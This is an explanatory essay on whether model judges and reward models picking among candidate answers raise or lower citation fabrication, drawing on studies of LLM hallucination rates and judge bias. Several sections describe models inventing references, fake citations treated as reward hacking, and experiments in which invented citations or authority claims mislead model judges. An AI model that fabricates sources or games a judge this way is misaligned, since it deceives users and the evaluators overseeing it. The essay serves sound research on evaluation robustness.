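# Does letting a model choose among candidate answers raise or lower fabrication?

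## What a selector does and how its effect on fabrication is measured

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. Many AI systems collect several answers, from one model or from different ones, and then use a further step to pick one, rank them or merge them before showing the user a result. Language models also fabricate, which means they report findings nobody made and cite papers nobody wrote, usually in the right format and with a plausible title. The further step could filter out these fabrications or favour the answers that contain them.

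Suppose a nurse asks whether zinc tablets shorten a cold, and wants references. The system collects four drafts:

- Draft A cites three real papers, and each supports the sentence it stands behind.
- Draft B cites two real papers and one that does not exist.
- Draft C cites three real papers but gives one of them the wrong year.
- Draft D cites a real paper for a result that the paper does not contain.

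Another model reads the drafts and returns one of them. If the system picked a draft at random, the nurse would see the invented paper one time in four. Whether she now sees it more or less often depends on what makes the model choose one draft over another. The invented paper may well make draft B more likely to be chosen, because an invented title can fit the question more closely than any real one.

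### Selectors, judges and other rules

The four drafts form the *candidate pool*. A *selector* is a model that returns one candidate from the pool unchanged. It is often a *judge*, a language model prompted to score, compare or rank answers. It can also be a *reward model*, which is trained on people's preferences between answers and outputs a score. The common method is *best-of-N*, which draws N answers, scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. Unless the system adds a *look-up*, which checks a source against a database or the web, a judge or reward model has only the text of the drafts and what it learned in training.

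Voting picks the answer that occurs most often, so it needs no judge. It works for a multiple-choice letter or a number but hardly works for four paragraphs with different reference lists. In *synthesis*, a model writes a new answer from the candidates. A selector can only pass on a fabrication that is already in the pool, whereas synthesis can remove draft B's invented paper and keep the rest of the draft, or add an invented paper that none of the drafts had. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns a pool into one output.

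### What counts as a fabrication

A *fabrication* is a stated fact or source that does not exist. Only draft B contains one. Draft C has an ordinary error, and draft D has an *unsupported citation*, a real source that does not say what the draft cites it for. A reader who checks only whether each reference exists will catch the fabrication in B but miss the unsupported citation in D.

The measured failure rate can depend heavily on whether it counts real sources that don't support the claim or only invented ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put questions of Colombian law to 15 models without internet access, and a language-model judge classified 5,140 of the legal norms that the models cited. It marked 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real norms that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as non-existent. The failure rate is therefore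 46.8% if both kinds of error count and 1.6% if only invented norms do. Human lawyers agreed with the judge's combined flag for "wrong or invented" in 91% of the cases where an answer cited a norm, but the split between wrong and invented rests on the judge. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, also calls a wrong but existing article a "fabrication", so her rates, like the 46.8% figure, include both kinds of error.

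Some errors are hard to distinguish from fabrication. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author and invented coauthors. Because the paper exists, this counts as an error under the definition above, though the invented names could arguably be called fabrication.

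Most research on selection measures accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) or preference (which answer people or a judge like better), rather than either kind of citation failure. Both measures can change while the number of fabrications stays the same.

### When choosing between two answers helps

Take two answers to the same question. Each contains at least one fabrication with probability f, independently of the other. The selector has a *discrimination rate* a, which is how often it prefers the clean answer when exactly one of the two contains a fabrication. The possible cases are these:

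- Both answers contain a fabrication, with probability f². The selector returns one whatever it does.
- Neither does, with probability (1−f)². The selector cannot go wrong.
- Exactly one does, with probability 2f(1−f). The selector returns the bad answer with probability 1−a.

The fabrication rate after selection is therefore

f² + 2f(1−f)(1−a).

A single answer has rate f. Subtracting f from the expression and collecting terms leaves

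f(1−f)(1−2a).

The factor f(1−f) is positive whenever models fabricate sometimes but not always, so the sign of the effect depends only on a. Selection lowers the fabrication rate if a is above one half, raises it if a is below one half, and leaves it unchanged if a is exactly one half, which is equivalent to choosing at random.

With f = 0.30, a selector with a = 0.7 lowers the fabrication rate to 21.6%, while one with a = 0.4 raises it to 34.2%. A perfect selector would reach 9%, and one that always picked the fabricated answer from a mixed pair would reach 51%.

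A selector has a discrimination rate even if it isn't looking for fabrications. For example, the rate for a judge that simply favors longer answers falls below one half if the longer answer in a mixed pair is more often the one containing a fabrication. A selector can therefore do worse than chance even when nothing is wrong with its ability to follow instructions.

Selection removes a smaller share of fabrications when they are more common. Dividing the change by f gives the relative change, (1−f)(1−2a). At a = 0.7, selection removes almost 40% of fabrications when they are rare, 28% at f = 0.30, and only 4% at f = 0.90. On questions where a model nearly always invents something, most pairs contain no clean answer to choose.

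With more than two candidates, the pairwise rate no longer determines the result, but an *oracle*, an imagined perfect selector, gives the best possible one. It fails only when every candidate contains a fabrication, which happens with probability f^N for N independent answers. At f = 0.30, this is 9% for two answers, 0.8% for four, and less than 0.01% for eight. Real candidates are not independent, since models tend to fail on the same questions, so the lowest achievable rate is higher. In studies of accuracy, the relevant quantity is the *co-failure rate*, the share of questions on which every candidate is wrong.

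### Lower than what?

The comparison so far has been with a random candidate from the pool. This is the natural baseline when all drafts come from one model, because a random draft is what the user would have received without selection. When the drafts come from different models, the best single model on its own is a more demanding baseline.

On the same data, a selector can do better than a randomly chosen candidate but worse than the best single model. Manrique and colleagues also ran a majority vote of their 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, measuring accuracy rather than fabrication. The vote scored 0.843. That was about ten points above the models' mean of 0.746, which is the expected score of a randomly chosen model, and six points below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions (a co-failure rate of 1.6%), so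 a perfect selector would have scored well above both the vote and the best model.

The same thing happens with fabrications. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of its responses and DeepSeek-R1 33.6%. Suppose a selector chooses between one answer from each model. Assume, generously, that their fabrications are independent and that the selector discriminates equally well whichever model wrote the clean answer. With fabrication rates f₁ and f₂ and discrimination rate a, the selector's fabrication rate is f₁f₂ + [f₁(1−f₂) + f₂(1−f₁)](1−a). At a = 0.7, this is 15.7%, which is lower than the 23.3% from choosing at random but higher than the 13.0% from using Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. To improve on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the selector would need a discrimination rate above 0.77.

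This baseline is somewhat unfair because it assumes the user knows which model is best, and studies usually identify that model using the same questions they use for the comparison. But users can consult published rankings, and a system that generates several answers per question should probably have to beat a single model that generates one.

Better prompting is another alternative that takes little compute. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchMath-14K*, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, gave 500 of the problems to a Qwen3 model with and without a prompt that required a genuine attempt and an explicit list of unresolved steps. Another language model labelled 38% of responses as having apparently invented citations without the prompt, and 7% with it. A perfect selector choosing between two independent responses, each with a 38% chance of invented citations, would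 have lowered the rate to about 14%.

### The share of citations and the number a reader meets

The f in the formula is a rate per answer, but many audits report a rate per citation. At the same rate per citation, an answer that cites more references is more likely to contain an invented one. If each reference independently has an 8.5% chance of being invented, an answer with four references has about a 30% chance of containing at least one invention, and an answer with eight has about a 51% chance.

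Son and colleagues gave 90 of their problems to eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), pairing each model from 2025 with a successor from 2026. The models had no internet access. A language model then extracted everything that looked like a reference from their reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, and a search agent checked whether each source existed.

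| Older model → newer model | References per trace | Invented per trace | Invented share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

The newer generation is worse by share in two pairs, level in one and clearly better in one, but worse by count in all four. In the smaller Qwen pair, for example, the share hardly moved while the number of invented references rose more than fivefold. Son and colleagues hypothesize that recent training with search tools teaches models to cite, and that models keep citing when the tools are gone. Their counts come from reasoning traces, so they do not measure how many invented references reach the final answer.

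A selector that regularly picks the draft with more citations can double the number of invented citations the reader sees without changing the share of citations that are invented.

Refusals can also make a fabrication rate misleading. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models named software packages that do not exist, an error related to citation fabrication. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest invented share of package mentions, 5.02%, but the lowest rate per answer, 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts. Any rule that can decline to answer will look good on a per-answer rate, so the rate needs to be reported with the number of refusals.

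### How often current models fabricate

Models still often fabricate references when they cite from memory. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, without web search. In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026, and individual models ranged from 10.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 98.4% (Ministral 3B, a very small model). Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the prompts, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabricated. The test may be harsher than everyday use, since 50 of the 69 passages came from papers that had an invented reference at the point where the model was asked for one.

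*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten models, mostly smaller or cheaper ones. The share with no match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, about a fivefold difference. The difference in counts was nearly tenfold, with 406 unmatched citations from GPT-5-mini and 3,885 from Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same prompts. The paper also reports rates of 74.1% for prompts asking for recent work and 55.0% for those asking for foundational work, which are inconsistent with the 41.7% overall rate implied by its table of models. The per-model figures seem safer to use.

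Such counts can be too high or too low. When Naser had a model with web search recheck 75 citations that his procedure had classed as fabricated, 8 turned out to be real. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), automatic matching left 36–61% of citations unresolved in nearly all conditions, and a manual check of 35 of these found 16 fabrications and 4 real papers. Studies that don't count unresolved citations as fabricated will tend to underreport fabrication.

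Topic matters as well. Alrajeh's three freely available models gave wrong, non-existent or repealed articles in 0–8% of responses about the EU's data-protection regulation and in 38–53% of responses about its Saudi counterpart, whether she asked in English or Arabic. (She obtained only 372 of 720 planned responses, and most of the failures were existing articles cited for the wrong matter.)

When the prompt supplies a list of references, models rarely cite anything outside it. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about ten references from such a list, and no model had more than 1.2% of its citations fall outside it. The rate was 0.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for GPT-5. Live web search is less effective. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that systems with web search still invent citations.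 Models also still invent facts when they are given documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked 35 open-weight models about people and details that the supplied documents did not contain. With 32,000 tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one), the best model made up an answer 1.19% of the time and other strong models did so 5–7% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, every model he tested exceeded 10%.

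*HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero checked the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found fabricated citations that had passed peer review in 53 of them.

Because f ranges from near zero to above one half, a selector can do real good or real harm, and people disagree about which to expect. Some expect selection to lower fabrication because recognising a bad answer is easier than writing a good one, which would put a above one half. Others expect it to raise fabrication because selectors reward answers that read as complete and coherent, and invented material helps an answer read that way. Still others think the outcome depends on how often the candidate pool contains a clean answer and whether the combining rule can check a source or return nothing.

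## The view that a selector lowers fabrication

People who expect selection to lower fabrication think that checking an answer is easier than writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. In their view, a model that invents a paper while drafting could still recognise that the paper is made up when it reads the draft.

A popular but disputed explanation of fabrication also supports this view. A model writes one word at a time, so once it has written "Adam Kalai was born on" it has to continue with a date, even if it hasn't learned the right one. A judge reads the finished sentence, so it doesn't have to supply a date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, don't accept this explanation. They point out that people also produce one word at a time, and they trace the errors to the way training fits a model to text. But they do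 think judging is in some sense easier than writing, because a writer implicitly has to answer "is this valid?" about every statement it could make, and they prove a theorem that connects the two tasks.

### The inequality

The theorem concerns a *base model*, a language model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns the statistics of a large body of text. It reads

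err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The terms are these:

- V is the set of plausible statements that are valid, E is the set of plausible statements that are errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. Any falsehood puts a statement in E, so E covers much more than fabrication.
- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on a yes/no test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half the test items are valid statements from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are random members of E, all equally likely. The model's answer counts as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, and as "error" otherwise.
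- δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's own statements pass the threshold and how often statements from the training text do.

The theorem follows from bounding the two ways the model can fail the test, which are rejecting valid statements and accepting errors. Each kind of item makes up half the test, so 2·err_iiv equals the share of valid items that the model rejects plus the share of E that it accepts. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the accepted share of E is at most the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The rejected share of valid items equals, to within δ, the probability that the model generates a statement it would reject. Such a statement is either an error or valid, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has at most 1/|E|. The accepted and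 rejected errors together have probability err, so 2·err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the theorem rearranged.

The last two terms are often small. One is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays in a fixed format, there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so this term is about 0.5%. The other term, δ, should be close to zero, because otherwise the model could fit its training text better by scaling the probability of everything above the threshold up or down, and ordinary training finds such simple improvements. When both terms are small, a base model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies statements.

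If a model states a false birthday 30% of the time, the theorem implies that its error rate on the yes/no test is about 15% or less. This seems to suggest that the model would be a good selector, which is the closest the theorem comes to supporting this view.

### Why good classification need not give good selection

The false statements on the yes/no test are random members of E, while those in a candidate pool are ones the model actually wrote. A model can therefore do well on the test and still be poor at choosing between its own drafts. Suppose a model gives probability one half to a person's real birthday and one half to one particular wrong date. On the test it accepts both dates and rejects the other 363, so it fails only when shown that wrong date, which is 0.14% of all items. Yet half of the birthdays it writes are wrong. If one draft contains the real date and the other the wrong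 one, the model gives them equal probability, so its discrimination rate is one half.

For some facts, classifying an answer as right or wrong is as hard as writing one. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, a model can't infer it from other birthdays. A model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies half the test items, and when it writes a date, it is wrong 99.7% of the time. The two sides of the theorem's inequality are almost equal here, and the model's probabilities are useless for choosing between two drafts.

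Kalai and colleagues call such cases arbitrary facts and prove a separate bound for them. In their model each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. The *singleton rate* sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

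where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The singleton rate matters because, by an old result of Alan Turing's, it estimates how often a new question will be one that the training text never answered. If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that occur once, a well-calibrated model will get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model comes close to this minimum, so the bound isn't just an artefact of the proof.

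References probably combine pattern and arbitrary fact. A model can learn what a title about zinc and colds usually looks like, but it can't infer from that which titles exist. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, uses references to non-existent articles as its example of the problem. *Innovation* (2026) restates that paper's result in terms of *missing mass*, the probability that the next true statement is absent from the training text. In this version, a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly that rate, provided the training text is small compared with the number of unseen statements. A judge trained on the same text lacks the same facts, so to do better it needs other information, such as different training data or a look-up.

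Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Even a perfect selector choosing among them would have had to return a wrong title.

The sudoku comparison works better when the question itself contains what a checker needs. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. A judge that did the same could reject the wrong drafts without remembering anything. In a talk about *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the general rule that pretrained models must hallucinate on content they cannot classify as valid or invalid. More reasoning can make that classification possible for letters in a word, but it is hard to see how reasoning alone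 could do so for the title of an obscure paper.

The bound also doesn't fully apply to the products people use, because later training can make δ large. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never errs, but it is poorly calibrated. A selector could therefore also lower fabrication by picking the draft that says "I don't know", if its scoring allows that. Kalai and colleagues show that if a grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, "I don't know" is never the best reply, however unlikely a guess is to be correct. A judge that scores drafts this way would rank an invented reference with a small chance of being real above "I don't know".

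### A selector that is never wrong

Another argument concerns what a good enough selector would achieve, regardless of how hard judging is. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy is optimal for best-of-N. They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward, an imagined score that captures what people really want.

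A perfectly accurate reward model ranks any N candidates in the same order as the true reward does, so its top candidate has the highest true reward. No other selector can do better when choosing from the same pool. Since this is true of every pool, it is true on average. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, but training a language model with a reward model also depends on the distances between them. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model can be less effective for training than an inaccurate one.

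For fabrication, the result depends on two assumptions in "perfectly accurate". First, the true reward must rank clean answers above answers with fabrications. If it reflects what readers prefer, and readers like a well-referenced answer without checking the references, a perfect selector will pick answers with invented references. Second, the selector must rank every pair correctly. An accuracy of 90% doesn't guarantee less fabrication, because the errors may fall on the pairs where only one answer contains a fabrication. If 5% of answers contain a fabrication, 9.5% of pairs will have one clean and one fabricated answer. A selector that got all of these pairs wrong and every other pair right would have an accuracy of 90.5%, but its discrimination rate would be zero and the fabrication rate would rise from 5% to 9.75%.

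Real reward models were far from perfect in experiments by Razin and colleagues, who trained five of them to predict preferences simulated with a larger reward model. The five correctly ranked 58.7% to 66.0% of answer pairs sampled from the small language model in the experiments, and 63.0% to 76.2% of pairs from a standard dataset. The reward model that did best on the dataset did worst on the language model's own answers. A selector in use chooses only from the answers in its pool, so a good benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well it chooses. However, these figures measure agreement with a preference score, and nobody checked the answers for invented facts.

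### A reward model that reads quotations

A selector's task is easier when it has some evidence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind that DeepMind built from a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search and took the top results. The model then cycled through these documents, reading one at a time, until it had written more answers than there were documents, and it backed each answer with a quotation. A reward model scored the answers, and the system showed the user the one with the highest score.

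The reward model was trained on people's comparisons of two answers, each with its quotation. The raters marked whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and for 67% of questions from ELI5, which ask for longer explanations. The best number of candidates was 64 for Natural Questions and 16 for ELI5.

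These percentages describe the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of selection. GopherCite also had a separate safeguard against invented quotations: while the model was writing a quotation, the software allowed only verbatim text from the retrieved document. Without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after its initial fine-tuning. The constraint could eliminate the misquotations in the other 25% before the reward model scored any answers.

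Better evidence for the reward model comes from using its scores to decline questions. When GopherCite declined the third of questions on which its best answer scored lowest, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. These figures imply that about 40% of the withheld answers on Natural Questions were bad, compared with 10% of the rest, and about 59% compared with 20% on ELI5. The scores therefore carried information about quality. But this test compares answers to different questions, so a reward model could do well by recognising hard questions. A selector has to separate good from bad answers to the same question, which may be harder.

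Menick and colleagues also warn that a supported answer can be false. Their system treated whatever Google returned as reliable, and in tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to draw out common misconceptions, it could find real quotations for untrue claims. A selector that rewards support should reduce unsupported citations, the fault of draft D in the nurse's example, but it doesn't protect against sources that are wrong.

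### A judge in place of a vote

Practitioners still make the same case. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes how a University of Aveiro team replaced voting with a judge for BioASQ, an annual competition in answering biomedical questions from the research literature. Under the team's old rules, the majority answer won on yes/no questions, with ties going to "yes", and list answers kept every item that at least half the models had named. The team objected that voting treats all models as equally reliable and doesn't check whether the retrieved text supports an answer.

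The new system produced candidates with four models, up to six prompts and two sources of context, giving up to 48 per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash read them together with the retrieved text and scored each for correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then merged the best ones, so the system combined selection with synthesis. Ribeiro and colleagues made the change because they expected a judge to penalise hallucinations that a vote would miss, and to identify when candidates contained complementary information.

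The results support the second reason better than the first. In the competition's second batch of questions, the team entered two judge-based runs and three in which several models debated an answer. The table gives the scores for the stage in which systems had to find their own documents. List F1 rewards naming all the correct items and no incorrect ones. ROUGE-2 compares the word pairs in a paragraph-length answer with those in a reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference's pairs that the answer contains, and F1 also penalises extra text.

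| | List F1 | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-2 F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, best candidate | 0.315 | 0.284 | 0.098 |
| Judge, best three candidates | 0.323 | 0.283 | 0.096 |
| Three debating groups | 0.178–0.248 | 0.176–0.228 | 0.124–0.132 |
| Median of all entrants | 0.254 | 0.206 | 0.129 |

The judge-based runs were clearly better at lists, and their paragraphs ranked third and fourth in the competition for recall. But the paragraphs ranked 49th and 51st for F1 because they were long. Longer answers can contain more unsupported claims, but the scores don't measure whether these did. ROUGE is also a poor guide to what readers think. In the previous year's competition, human evaluators rated one of the team's high-scoring systems poorly, and this year's human ratings had not yet come out.

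Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the judge outperformed majority voting, but their tables contain no direct comparison. In the first batch, they mainly used voting and scored close to the median on lists. In the second, their judge-based runs scored well above the median. But the batches had different questions and candidate models, so the judge may not explain the difference. The judge was also given reference answers when these were available, which a system answering a nurse's question would not have. No one counted hallucinations before or after the change, so the claim that a judge penalises them, which was a reason for building the system, is untested.

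The case for selection is therefore most convincing when the selector has evidence to read, as in GopherCite and the BioASQ system, or when a proof assumes that the selector is accurate. A judge that sees only the nurse's four drafts has no such evidence, and its accuracy can't be assumed. It can still help if it is better at recognising fabrications than at avoiding them. The SELF-[IN]CORRECT experiments compare these two abilities directly. But for papers it doesn't remember, the judge can only go by how the drafts read.

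## The view that a selector raises fabrication by rewarding coherence

A judge has to return one of the drafts even if it can't recall whether a cited paper exists. People who expect selection to raise fabrication think the judge will return the draft that looks best supported, and an invented source is an easy way to make a draft look well supported. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) starts from the observation that an invented citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Here the measure is whether an answer looks sourced, which stands for whether it is sourced.

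### How an invented reference can win

Suppose the nurse asks whether zinc shortens colds in hospital staff who work nights, a question nobody has studied. One draft cites a real trial in the general population and includes the caveat "I know of no trial in night workers." Another cites the same trial and an invented one, "Zinc supplementation and cold duration in night-shift nurses". The selector receives the question, the two drafts and its instructions, which might list accuracy, relevance and completeness as criteria.

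The second draft looks more relevant because its invented title repeats the terms of the question, and more complete because the first draft openly leaves something out. Its claim also agrees perfectly with its reference, because the model wrote the reference to fit the claim. Real papers rarely fit this well, since researchers chose their patients and doses before the nurse asked her question. The second draft's only flaw is that the trial doesn't exist, and nothing in the text shows this. The selector may not recognise the title, but it won't recognise many obscure real titles either.

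A reward model can learn the same preference from people. Suppose raters compare answers without checking references. If two answers differ only in that one cites a real paper and the other an invented one, the raters can't tell which is which, so the reward model can't learn from their choices which papers exist. If one answer has a reference where the other has an acknowledged gap, the raters will probably prefer the one with the reference. The reward model then learns to prefer a reference, real or invented, to an acknowledged gap.

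This is enough to push the discrimination rate a below one half. Take the pairs in which exactly one answer contains a fabrication. In a share g of them, the clean answer is clean because it leaves a gap, and in the rest it is clean because its references are real. Let p be how often the selector prefers an invented reference to a gap, and r how often it prefers a real reference to an invented one. Then

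a = (1−g)r + g(1−p).

If the selector can't tell real references from invented ones, r is one half and a, the chance that it picks a clean answer over a fabricated one, equals ½ − g(p − ½). This is below one half whenever some clean answers have gaps and the selector picks inventions over gaps more than half the time. If 40% of clean answers have gaps (g = 0.4) and the selector picks the invention over the gap 80% of the time (p = 0.8), a is 0.38, and choosing between two answers raises the fabrication rate from 30% to 35%. To break even at these values, the selector would have to pick the real reference over the invented one 70% of the time (r = 0.7).

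Both p and r are open to dispute. A judge instructed to reward honesty about gaps could have a p below one half, in which case the gaps would help. A judge could also have a high r on topics whose literature its training data covers well.

### Scoring solutions without the question

If selectors mainly reward coherence, they should rank answers without needing to know much about the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this with reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems by how likely they are to be correct. They sampled several solutions to each problem and scored them again after altering the input. In some tests they removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. In others they paired the solution with a different question or changed the numbers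 in the question.

Removing the question affected the scores least and kept the ranking of the candidates closest to the original. Xu and colleagues then ran best-of-N with the altered inputs. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of the selected solutions on four sets of problems. An outcome reward model scores a solution as a whole, while a process reward model scores its steps.

| Answering model and selector | No selection | Normal selection | Question removed | Wrong question |
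| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, process reward model, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, outcome reward model, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, process reward model, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, selection kept between 71% and 81% of its benefit. With the wrong question, the two selectors for Llama did slightly worse than no selection. So the reward models do use the question, but they seem to use it mostly to check that the solution matches. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess coherence more than they understand the problem. That conclusion may be a little strong, since a mathematics solution usually repeats the numbers it needs, and a human marker could often grade it without seeing the question too.

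Coherence is a useful guide in mathematics, because selection without the question still beat no selection in all three rows. A wrong step tends to conflict with something else in the solution, but an invented reference doesn't have to conflict with anything. It is also made to match the question, so it would pass both checks that these reward models appear to make. However, the experiment measured accuracy on mathematics problems, so it supports the argument about fabrication only by analogy.

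### Adding false authority to answers

Researchers have tested the effect of references more directly by adding them to answers and checking whether judges change their choices. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, mention earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues in which fabricated citations made judges less accurate. In their own test of 150 answer pairs, each judge chose between two answers, then chose again after another language model had added an invented citation to one. Judges sometimes change their choice for no apparent reason, so Ye and colleagues also measured how often a judge repeated its choice when nothing had changed.

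| Judge | Same choice, nothing changed | Same choice, invented citation added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% |

The citation made a large difference to ChatGPT's choices and almost none to GPT-4-Turbo's, though the comparison is approximate because the first column covers the whole dataset from which the 150 pairs came. Invented web addresses changed the judges' choices less than invented books or quotations did. The figures include changes in either direction, so we can't tell from them how many judges moved towards the answer with the citation. In their case studies, though, Ye and colleagues found a judge openly favouring answers because they contained citations, even fake ones.

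Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, attached statements of authority to wrong answers and measured how the accuracy of five model judges changed. Two of the judges reason at length before answering. On multiple-choice questions with ten options, average accuracy fell from 61% to 47% in mathematics, from 55% to 39% in chemistry, from 68% to 51% in history and from 77% to 66% in psychology. Reasoning gave only partial protection. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two reasoning judges, lost 3 percentage points in mathematics but 13 in chemistry and 17 in history.

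The same manipulation had almost no effect on three sets of answer pairs that people had ranked, and it raised average accuracy by 8 points on a fourth. Wang and colleagues suggest that an appeal to an expert may prompt a judge to check an answer more carefully. The gain could also be noise. GPT-4o scored 66% on the fourth set before the manipulation and 80% after it, but it scored 76% on the same set, unmodified, in another of their experiments. The falls on factual questions are harder to explain as noise, because average accuracy on unmodified questions differed by at most 5 points between the two experiments. Still, choosing between two written answers is closer to what a selector does than picking one of ten options, so the results on answer pairs count against the view that references mislead selectors.

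More recent judges are still susceptible. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. A language model rewrote each wrong answer to include one or two invented citations. One cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die when their owners charge them past 100%. The judge had to pick the correct answer, which had no citation. The table shows how often it did so with a standard prompt, with a prompt that warned it about fake authority, and after it had criticised its own first choice.

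| Judge | Standard prompt | With a warning | After self-criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The test has no baseline with unmodified answers. The prompts also had the correct answers rewritten to sound casual or unsure, so the citations may not be responsible for all the errors. Another test by Yin and colleagues, also on TruthfulQA, provides a partial control. They made the wrong answers sound certain and the correct ones hesitant, without adding citations. The three judges picked the correct answer 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time, so a difference in confidence misled them much less than the invented citations did.

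Since each pair contains one answer with an invented source and one without, the figures for the standard prompt are also discrimination rates, and none is below one half. A selector with Claude Opus 4.6's rate would lower a fabrication rate of 30% to about 18%, and one with Gemma's rate would leave it almost unchanged. So a judge with a strong bias towards references can still lower fabrication overall if something else in the answer reveals it. In this test, the wrong answers contain familiar misconceptions, which a judge can often reject without considering the citation. In the nurse's drafts, the claims next to real and invented references may be equally plausible.

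The failures of self-criticism show that a judge can prefer an answer for its relevance even after identifying its claim as false. Of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong at first, self-criticism corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. In the failures, the model typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but judged its choice unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The correct answer said hesitantly that there is no link with the vaccine, and the other said that the paper had documented one. The paper is real but retracted, so this is not a fabricated source. The model identified the research as fraudulent but kept the second answer because it addressed the question more directly.

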